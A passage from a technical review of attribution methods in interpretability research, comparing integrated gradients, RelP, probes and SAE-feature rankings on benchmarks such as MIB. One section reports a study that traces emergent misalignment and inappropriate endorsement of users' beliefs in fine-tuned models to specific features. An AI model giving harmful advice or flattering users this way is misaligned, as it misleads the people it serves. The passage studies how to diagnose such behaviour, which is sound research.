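Arora and colleagues used both measures to compare RelP with integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In a prompt such as "The athlete that the managers", for example, the next verb should be "like", not "likes". They ranked components on 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence types, then tested the circuits on 40 other pairs, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation.

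RelP reached almost perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 MLP neurons. Integrated gradients with ten backward passes needed more neurons than RelP did, and it needed fewer SAE features than neurons. RelP was only slightly better than integrated gradients for SAE features of the MLP outputs, and no better for SAE features of the residual stream. The ranking of the two methods stayed the same when the researchers computed the scores from a zero baseline instead of a second prompt, and when they used zero ablation for the test.

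The choice of units mattered much more than the choice of score. Circuits built from neurons inside the MLP, before its second matrix, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output. Circuits of SAE features are harder to compare because they could include the reconstruction error as a component, so part of their faithfulness may come from information that no feature represents.

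It also matters which version of integrated gradients a study uses. Arora and colleagues moved the internal activations from the reference to their actual values, as Marks and colleagues had done. A second version, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, moves the input embeddings instead and computes

(total change in y) × (average of ∂F/∂y along the path)

This is almost the conductance described earlier, but it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in y, whereas conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step. The two agree if y changes at a constant rate. In the earlier example with y₁ = x, y₂ = x² and an output of y₁ × y₂, conductance gives 1/3 and 2/3. The version by Hanna and colleagues gives 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 5/6 instead of 1. It is popular because one set of runs covers every layer, but its scores are not guaranteed to sum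 to the change in the output.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare such methods on the same prompts, replacement values and measures. Its circuit track has four tasks: the name task, arithmetic, questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The components are attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them, not SAE features.

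The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve with two scores. CPR is the area under the curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better). Faithfulness of 1 at every size would give a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If faithfulness were 1.5 at every size, the circuits would exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer, yet CPR would rise to 1.5 while CMD would worsen to 0.5.

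The table uses CMD to compare attribution patching of connections with and without integrated gradients. All three methods take their replacement values from a second prompt. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7.

| Task and model | Single gradient | IG over inputs | IG over activations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
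| Names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Hard science, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average of all 11 combinations | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that IG over inputs performs best on average. But on CMD, its lead over a single gradient comes entirely from the name task on Qwen. Without that result, the single gradient would be slightly ahead, at 0.068 against 0.073. On CPR, IG over inputs beats the single gradient in all 11 combinations, sometimes by a lot (3.20 against 1.29 for the name task on Gemma). This advantage comes mostly from finding components that push towards the right answer. CPR values far above 1 mean the circuits leave out much of what pushes against it.

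The clear improvement that RelP brings for individual neurons doesn't show up for whole heads and MLPs. On the five tasks for Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report an average CMD (lower is better) of 0.08 for the best variant of RelP, the same as for a single gradient, and 0.10 for IG over inputs. RelP had the lowest score, alone or tied, on three of the tasks.

Later work has improved the scores by combining methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged several attribution scores with a learned selection of connections, which raised CPR for the name task on GPT-2 to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for IG over inputs alone. Another team noticed that the IG score of some connections changes sign from one sample of prompts to the next, and removed those connections. This gave some of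 the best CMD scores, but on colour questions with Llama it scored 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 for IG over inputs.

A higher CPR does not always mean a better method. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a competing method, finds that most of the CPR lead of the recent method Matryoshka Attribution on the benchmark comes from overshoot. IG remains the usual choice in practice. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) recommends it as the default for attribution patching and lists RelP among its experimental methods.

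### Exact single effects can lose

The benchmark also includes a method that patches each connection separately and ranks the connections by their exact measured effects. It has the best CMD for the name task on GPT-2, at 0.02, but on Qwen it scores 0.49, while the three gradient methods compared above score 0.15 or less. This suggests that the benchmark doesn't simply reward accurate estimates of single effects.

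Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. They also point out that exact patching measures each connection with all the others in place, whereas the benchmark removes most connections at once. Connections that can substitute for each other have small effects when patched alone, so a ranking by exact single effects can leave all of them out. A method may therefore be good at finding a working set of components, which the benchmark tests, but poor at predicting single ablations, or the reverse.

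An older method, ACDC, accounts for interactions between components by removing connections one at a time. It tests each removal with the earlier ones still in place, and keeps it only if the output stays nearly the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC circuits with IG-based circuits of the same size in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, the ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while the IG circuits kept only 2% to 15%. The comparison favours ACDC because its stopping point determined the circuit size, and IG circuits did better with more connections. Still, the gap is far larger than any between gradient methods on the benchmark, which suggests that interactions between components can matter more than precise estimates of each component's own effect.

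### What a faithful circuit leaves open

A circuit can have perfect faithfulness and completeness even if some of its features have the wrong scores. For example, a model might have four features, a, b, c and d, each with an activation of 1 and a reference of 0. If the logit is 4a + 2b − 2c, then d has no effect and the full model's logit is 4.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---:|---:|
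| a | 1 | 0 |
| a and d | 1 | 0 |
| a, b and c | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The first three circuits score perfectly on both measures, even though the first leaves out b and c, each of which changes the logit by 2 when ablated, and the second includes d, which is incidental. A method that wrongly gave b and c scores of zero would pass the test. The order of features within a circuit doesn't affect the result, because faithfulness depends only on which features the circuit includes. The benchmark tests several circuit sizes, which constrains the scores more, but ten sizes can check only the rough order of thousands of components.

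Faithfulness can also rank whole circuits wrongly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits. They measured faithfulness by how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's, then counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. Among circuits from four discovery methods, including attribution patching with and without IG, the more faithful circuit gave the full model's answer less often than the other circuit in 13% to 24% of pairs.

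Some reversals are expected because probabilities and answers are different measures, and a small change in probability can flip an answer. In a related experiment, the researchers generated circuits by swapping some components of a known circuit for components outside it, then compared these circuits with one another. With replacement values from other prompts, the circuit that faithfulness wrongly scored higher was on average only 1 to 4 percentage points worse in the four tasks on ordinary language models. The choice of reference value had a much larger effect. With zero ablation on a task about comparing years, faithfulness scored the worse circuit higher in 53% of pairs, and that circuit was on average 26 points worse.

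Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replacement values, which change the inputs to the remaining components. A circuit can then score well because it handles those unusual inputs, rather than because it works like the full model. They selected 100 cases in which the worse circuit had scored higher on faithfulness and restored some of the original signals. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 of them. Because they also chose which signals to restore, this shows that the replacements can cause such errors, but not how often they do.

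Checking individual scores requires ablating features one at a time and choosing them from the whole ranking, including the bottom. The sign test by Guo and colleagues, described earlier, compared gradient scores with single ablations of SAE features. The circuit benchmarks don't make this comparison for either the sign or the size of the scores.

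## Choosing features by influence instead of activation

Each score describes one feature at one token of one prompt. Researchers usually have a broader question, such as which features make a model give harmful advice, so they combine thousands of scores into one number per feature, rank the features and test the top ones. How they combine the scores can change the ranking as much as the choice between influence and activation.

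### Combining scores over tokens and prompts

A feature's scores at the separate tokens of a prompt add up to the estimated effect of ablating it at every token. If s_p is this sum for prompt p, three common ways to combine n prompts are

signed mean = (1/n) Σ s_p

absolute mean = (1/n) Σ |s_p|

root mean square = √[(1/n) Σ s_p²]

Suppose a feature scores +1 on one prompt and −1 on another. Its signed mean is 0, so it looks incidental, although ablating it would change the output by about 1 on each prompt. The absolute mean and the root mean square are both 1. The signed mean is useful for checking whether removing the feature everywhere would push the output in one direction on average. But it can be 0 both for a feature that does nothing and for one that has opposite effects on different prompts.

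A rare, strong feature and a frequent, weak one can also have the same mean. The table compares three features over 100 prompts, with a reference of zero.

| Scores | Signed mean | Absolute mean | Root mean square | Absolute mean where active |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 on one prompt, inactive on 99 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 on every prompt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| +1 on 50 prompts, −1 on 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

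A rare feature that scores 10 on 1% of prompts has the same mean score as a frequent one that scores 0.1 on every prompt. Yet removing the rare feature would transform one answer in a hundred, while removing the frequent one might not change any. The root mean square ranks the rare feature higher because squaring gives more weight to large scores. Averaging only over the prompts where a feature is active widens the gap, but then one odd prompt can put a feature at the top. It is safer to report both how often a feature is active and its mean score when active. Their product is the mean over all prompts if the feature scores zero when inactive. With a mean baseline, inactive features can also have nonzero scores, which an average over active prompts leaves out.

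Averaging absolute values can make a feature with no effect look influential, because random errors no longer cancel out. Suppose such a feature's scores are off by 0.05 in a random direction on each of 100 prompts. The signed mean will typically be about 0.005 from zero, but the mean of the absolute values will be 0.05, and adding more prompts won't reduce it. Scoring some randomly chosen features the same way shows roughly how large a score can get without any real influence.

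The same choices come up when combining a feature's scores across the tokens of a prompt. A feature that scores +2 at one token and −2 at another has a total of 0, but the absolute values add up to 4. The total is right for predicting the effect of ablating the feature at every token, and the absolute values are better for finding features that matter at particular tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the same contribution a lower score in a longer prompt. A feature that scores 2 at one token and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.1 in a 20-token prompt and 0.01 in a 200-token prompt.

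In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They used ten-step integrated gradients to measure how much each hidden unit contributed to the network's highest logit. A channel in this network applies one filter at every location in the image, so its contributions vary by location much as a feature's scores vary by token. They therefore summed positive and negative contributions separately across locations. In early layers, the sizes of a channel's positive and negative totals were closely correlated, so its net contribution hid much of its influence. The correlation weakened in later layers.

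One shortcut is to average a feature's activation and its gradient separately and multiply the two averages. This omits a term:

mean of (a × g) = (mean of a) × (mean of g) + covariance of a and g

Here a is the activation, g is the gradient, and the covariance measures whether they tend to be high on the same prompts. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 1 on one prompt, and is off with a gradient of −1 on another. Its mean score is 1, but the product of the averages is 1 × 0 = 0. Guo and colleagues found that the covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 17% to 52% of the features they examined, depending on the model, and that including it reversed the sign of the score for 4% to 26%. The covariance is large for SAE features because they are off most of the time, which makes their activations vary widely relative to their average.

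### Why activation statistics don't determine influence

Many researchers select features without using gradients, by looking for activations that rise and fall with a behaviour across prompts. They use correlations, differences between group averages or the weights of a probe. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, no statistic of this kind determines what an intervention will do, because natural text varies the activations only in certain combinations, while an intervention can create a combination that never occurs in the text.

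For example, suppose that two features always have the same activation x in natural text, and the logit is always 2x. Several networks fit these observations:

| Logit | Effect of ablating a₁ when both features are at 1 |
|---|---|
| 2a₁ | Falls by 2 |
| a₁ + a₂ | Falls by 1 |
| 2a₂ | No change |
| 5a₂ − 3a₁ | Rises by 3 |

All four networks produce the same activations and the same logits on all natural text, so any correlation or probe weight is also the same. Yet a₁ supports the answer in two networks, has no effect on it in another and opposes it in the last. The gradient with respect to a₁ is different in each network because it depends on the network's weights as well as its observed behaviour.

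More varied text reduces the problem. A few prompts that activate a₁ without a₂ would rule out most of these networks. Guo and colleagues measured how far their interventions went beyond the observed variation, and found that a median of more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside it. The figure is this high partly because they compared prompts only with others that shared the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven prompts in a group. Eleven points can differ along at most ten directions, and the space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Larger groups would probably cover more of each edit.

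### Testing gradients and probes on new prompts

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE on the residual stream at one layer. Their eleven tasks include naming a country's capital or language, giving antonyms, completing patterns from examples, and adding and subtracting. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them. The target was the log-probability of the correct answer.

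For each feature, they fitted a probe that predicts this log-probability from how far the last token's state lies along the feature's decoder direction. The probe's slope gives one prediction of the effect of intervening on the feature, and the gradient gives another. They tested the gradient only at the actual activations, so the results don't show whether integrated gradients would select better features.

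When the researchers steered by a small amount, the gradient had the right sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and its median error in size was about 0.1% or less. The probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. The gradient's accuracy here is expected, because a gradient is by definition the response to a very small change. The researchers also tested larger steps, which are harder to predict, on another group of features. When they added each feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign in 95% to 98% of cases. At five times that amount, the measured response differed from the prediction by more than half in 65% to 74% of cases.

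They also ablated features one at a time and compared the measured effects with both predictions. The table lists the probe's results alongside the gradient's sign agreement of 91% to 97%, and gives the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured effects, averaged over tasks.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
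| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

In the two Gemma models the gradient nearly always had the right sign, but its correlation with the measured effects was only about 0.6.

The probe gets fewer than half of the signs right, partly because a prediction of zero counts as a miss. It predicts zero whenever a feature is inactive at the last token, the only place where it reads the state. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, 29% to 37% of the selected features had a noticeable gradient score but a predicted change of zero or close to it. When the probe was given an average over all prompt tokens instead, this fell to at most 2%. The sign still differed from that of the gradient score in 16% to 54% of cases, so reading the wrong token was only part of the problem.

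Finally, Guo and colleagues tested whether gradient scores select better groups of features. For each task, they used four-fifths of the prompts to choose up to ten features, then ablated those features together on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until each fifth had served as the test set. Across 28 combinations of model and task, they compared the average change in the answer's log-probability with the change from ablating same-size groups chosen by other rules.

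| Rival selection rule | Combinations where the gradient rule had the larger effect |
|---|---:|
| Correlation with the target | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test between high- and low-probability prompts | 28 of 28 |
| Slope of the probe | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in average activation | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI, a test of feature importance | 23 of 28 |

FDFI accounts for features whose activations depend on one another. The gradient rule did better than FDFI on average, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the choice of tasks. They designed this comparison before running it, but after seeing their main results.

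The rules also treated direction differently. The gradient rule chose features to maximise the group's total signed effect, so it favoured features that push the answer in the same direction. The rival rules ranked features one at a time and ignored direction, so their groups could mix features that raise the answer's probability with features that lower it. The test measured the average signed change, which put such groups at a disadvantage even if each feature in them mattered. The gradient rule would also leave out a feature that scores +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, because its scores average to zero.

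FDFI was also the statistical method in the earlier "Turkish" example, where its 23rd-ranked feature affected the answer much more than its top-ranked one. In two related prompts, ablating the same 23rd-ranked feature raised "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629, while ablating the top-ranked one changed neither by more than about 0.0001. None of these ablations changed the model's top answer.

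The prompt about Italian also shows why single scores can poorly predict the effect of removing a group. The summed scores of the ten features that the gradient rule selected predicted that removing them would clearly increase the probability of "Italian", but removing all ten lowered it to 0.593. The prediction for the 23rd-ranked feature alone was nearly exact on this prompt, so the error came from the larger change to the state.

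### Comparing two completions of the same prompt

A ranking can also be full of features that affect every possible answer. For example, a feature for medical text may raise the probability of any health advice, good or bad. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, remove this shared influence by comparing two completions that a model wrote for the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour of interest and one that doesn't.

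In their study, which OpenAI published, L is the loss on a completion, which is low when the model finds the completion likely. Let h_t be the state at prompt token t, and h̄ the average state over a large set of prompts. The score of feature i at that token is

δ_i,t = −(d_i · ∇L) × [d_i · (h_t − h̄)]

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at that token. The minus sign makes the score positive for a feature that makes the completion more likely. They average δ_i,t over the prompt's tokens, subtract the average for the other completion, and then average this difference over many pairs.

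The subtraction simplifies because a transformer's state at a prompt token doesn't depend on later tokens. The factor in square brackets is therefore the same for both completions, and only the gradient differs. The result is the ordinary gradient score with the difference between the two losses as its target, much like a logit difference for whole completions. A medical feature that raises the log-probability of both completions by 2 scores 0, while a hostile-language feature that raises one by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.3 scores 0.8.

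The formula also uses the state's projection onto the decoder direction instead of the SAE's activation, so a feature can get a score even when it is off, and features whose directions overlap share some of their scores. Strictly, the score estimates the effect of resetting that projection to its average, which is close to the directional ablation described earlier.

The first of two experiments used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. Such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions and selected the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two kinds of completion. For comparison, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. They then steered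 with each feature, either turning it down in the misaligned model or turning it up in an aligned model, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. They also steered with random features to find the range of effects that could occur by chance.

More of the features chosen by attribution could reduce or increase misalignment than of those chosen by activation, and their average effect was larger. A second experiment gave the same result, using 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes inappropriately endorsed a simulated user's beliefs. The same feature ranked first by attribution in both experiments. Turning it up increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, the largest effects of any selected feature. It activates on heated political argument, and turning it up makes the model write aggressive, extreme text.

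These experiments don't isolate the benefit of attribution, because the two selection methods also compared different things. The attribution scores compared two completions from one model, while the activation differences compared two models. Fine-tuning may change many activations unrelated to the behaviour, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning. A fairer test would rank features by how much their activations differ between the two completions. It would have to use the completion tokens, because the activations on the shared prompt are identical.

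The scores estimate what a feature contributed to completions the model had already written, so steering also isn't a direct test of them. Turning a feature down in the misaligned model is closer to an ablation than turning one up in an aligned model, but it can push the state well past the average the scores use as a reference. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the gradient alone is better suited to finding features for steering, but they didn't test a ranking by gradient. Their results are good evidence that attribution finds useful features for steering, but weaker evidence that those features caused the original misbehaviour.

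Melander and colleagues compared activations and contributions more evenly by applying the same procedure to both in ResNet-50. They summed each channel's values over an image and trained a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels whose values tended to vary together across 50,000 images. For each class of image, they then removed the top channels from the most closely associated group. When the groups were based on contributions, removing fewer channels was enough to stop the network from recognising the class. For example, removing 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from two such groups, greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected.

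Contributions had a built-in advantage because Melander and colleagues measured them towards the network's top logit. On a picture of a panda, the contributions therefore usually depend on the gradient of the "panda" logit, while activations contain no such information about the output. Melander and colleagues also used images from the same set to find and test the groups. The experiment still supports choosing by influence, although it used a different kind of network and tested channels instead of SAE features.

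### Probe features, random features and matched controls

Tiwari and colleagues, whose gradient ranking for true-or-false questions is described above, used ablation to test several rules for selecting features. They ranked SAE features by how closely their decoder directions matched the direction of a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from Gemma 2 9B's internal state. This ranking shared 12 of its top 100 features with their ranking by average absolute gradient, while fewer than one would be expected by chance.

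The researchers then removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False". They also measured the relative change in the probe's output.

| Features removed | Answers that switched | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chosen by probe direction and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
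| Largest average gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features closest to the probe direction changed the probe's output about three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but switched only half as many answers. It also removed more than twice as much of the state, so a smaller edit doesn't explain why fewer answers switched. A feature can therefore have a large effect on a probe's output without having much effect on the model's answers.

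The gradient ranking did no better than the probe direction, but the gradient alone ignores whether a feature is active, so this result isn't evidence against total logit attribution. The most successful set was the only one chosen using activations, and the study didn't test gradient times activation. Features high in both rankings work well, perhaps because requiring both removes some features that one ranking would wrongly include. Tiwari and colleagues suggest it is because these features are active as well as aligned with the probe, but neither ranking uses activation, so that can't be the explanation.

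Ranking features by absolute gradient also hides the direction of their effect. When the researchers removed more and more of the features high in both longer rankings, the share of switched answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126. The last 30 features pushed the answer in the opposite direction from the earlier ones, so removing them cancelled most of the effect. Removing the features did not make the model honest either. In one test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 switched answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

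The groups stayed in the same order on new statements, but the gap narrowed. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, removing the features high in both rankings switched 12.2% of answers. Removing an equal number high only in the probe ranking switched 8.5%, and removing random features switched 1%.

Random features are a weak control. If 16 features are picked at random from 16,384, few will be active on a given prompt, and removing inactive features does nothing, so almost any group of active features should have a larger effect. A stricter control uses random features that fire as often and as strongly as the selected ones.

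Hoang and colleagues used such a control in Gemma 2 2B. They selected features by activation alone, keeping those that fired at the last token on at least 90% of a task's examples. The four tasks were copying a word that had followed an earlier phrase, looking up a label for certain words, completing rules about invented words, and translating. They removed all the selected features at once and compared the effect with that of removing each of 20 groups of other features with similar activity. They did this with three types of SAE, on examples the model had originally answered correctly.

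In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the controls did on average, but the size of the drop varied widely. For the label task, removing nine features from one SAE cut accuracy to 18%, compared with 94% for the controls. For copying, removing five features from another SAE left accuracy at 96%, compared with 98% for the controls. The controls can't have matched the selected features exactly, because a feature that fired just as reliably would have met the selection rule too.

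Selecting by activation can therefore work, even though firing frequency is a weak predictor of importance across whole dictionaries. The prompts helped here because the words to copy or look up changed from one prompt to the next, so a feature that fired on nearly all the prompts was more likely to respond to the task than to a particular word.

When the examples are less varied, choosing features by activation can select ones that only accompany the behaviour being studied. Suppose a researcher looks for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on text that contains reasoning with activations on text that doesn't. A feature that responds to the word "therefore" would show a large difference even if it played no part in the reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested for this problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) and found that it happens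 often. According to Tiwari and colleagues' summary, features selected by such contrasts frequently reflect words that accompany reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

### "Causally inert" features that never fire

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, reports that up to 77% of features in a small artificial model were "causally inert". This result concerns a different problem and doesn't show that most SAE features have no effect. The model compressed 32 known concepts into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the model's internal state and matched each concept to the feature with the closest decoder direction, requiring an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) were inert, compared with only 2 in a well-trained one.

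Here, an inert feature is a matched feature that never fired when its concept was present, so ablating it could not change anything. The figure does not count features that are active but have little effect, which total logit attribution aims to identify. It shows a risk of matching features to concepts by decoder direction alone. Bal also checked GPT-2 Small, where 7 of 83 concepts had a close match and 1 of those 7 matched features was inert.

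Some of the inert features could still steer the model. This happened when the model had stored two concepts as opposite directions along one line. An SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so a feature for one concept fires only on that concept. But its decoder direction lies on the same line as the other concept, so adding that direction with the right sign can change the other concept too. In five such pairs, ablating the feature had exactly zero effect on the other concept, even though steering with it worked well.

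### When a feature's effect changes from prompt to prompt

Every way of combining scores assumes that they measure the same thing on each prompt. The earlier finding that a feature's effects on the logits seldom line up across contexts comes from a method that Hoang and colleagues call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, or FEGA. They removed each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded the change in all the logits each time. After scaling every change to length 1, so that only its direction mattered, they computed the average similarity between contexts:

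similarity = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ (over pairs j ≠ k) v_j · v_k

Here v_j is the scaled change in context j, and n is the number of contexts. The result is 1 if the feature always changes the logits in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the changes are unrelated. It is −1 if there are two contexts and the effects are exactly opposite. Further tests detect features whose effects switch between opposite directions or stay within a few dimensions.

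Of the 239 features selected for the four tasks above across the three SAEs, only 3 had one consistent effect. Another 3 had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had scattered effects, and 159 fit none of these categories.

The researchers also tested features that help the model recall which country a city is in. They expected these to be more stable because the information doesn't depend on the prompt. Of the 10,632 such features with enough data, 25 had one consistent effect, and about a fifth had effects confined to a few dimensions. Only 14 switched between two opposite directions, which is the clearest form of the earlier example where a feature had scores of +1 and −1. Sign changes are probably much more common in scores for a single token, because scattered effects will raise that token's logit in some contexts and lower it in others.

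The scaling may exaggerate how unstable the important features are. FEGA gives a tiny change the same weight as a large one, and the direction of a tiny change may be mostly noise. Some features whose effects look scattered may therefore be incidental, with no real effect. The results also come from a single layer of one model.

A suitable target can make such effects comparable for features that copy words. Suppose a feature raises the logit of the correct answer, which is "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. If the target is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's logit, the feature gets a positive score on both prompts, so even the signed mean will detect it.
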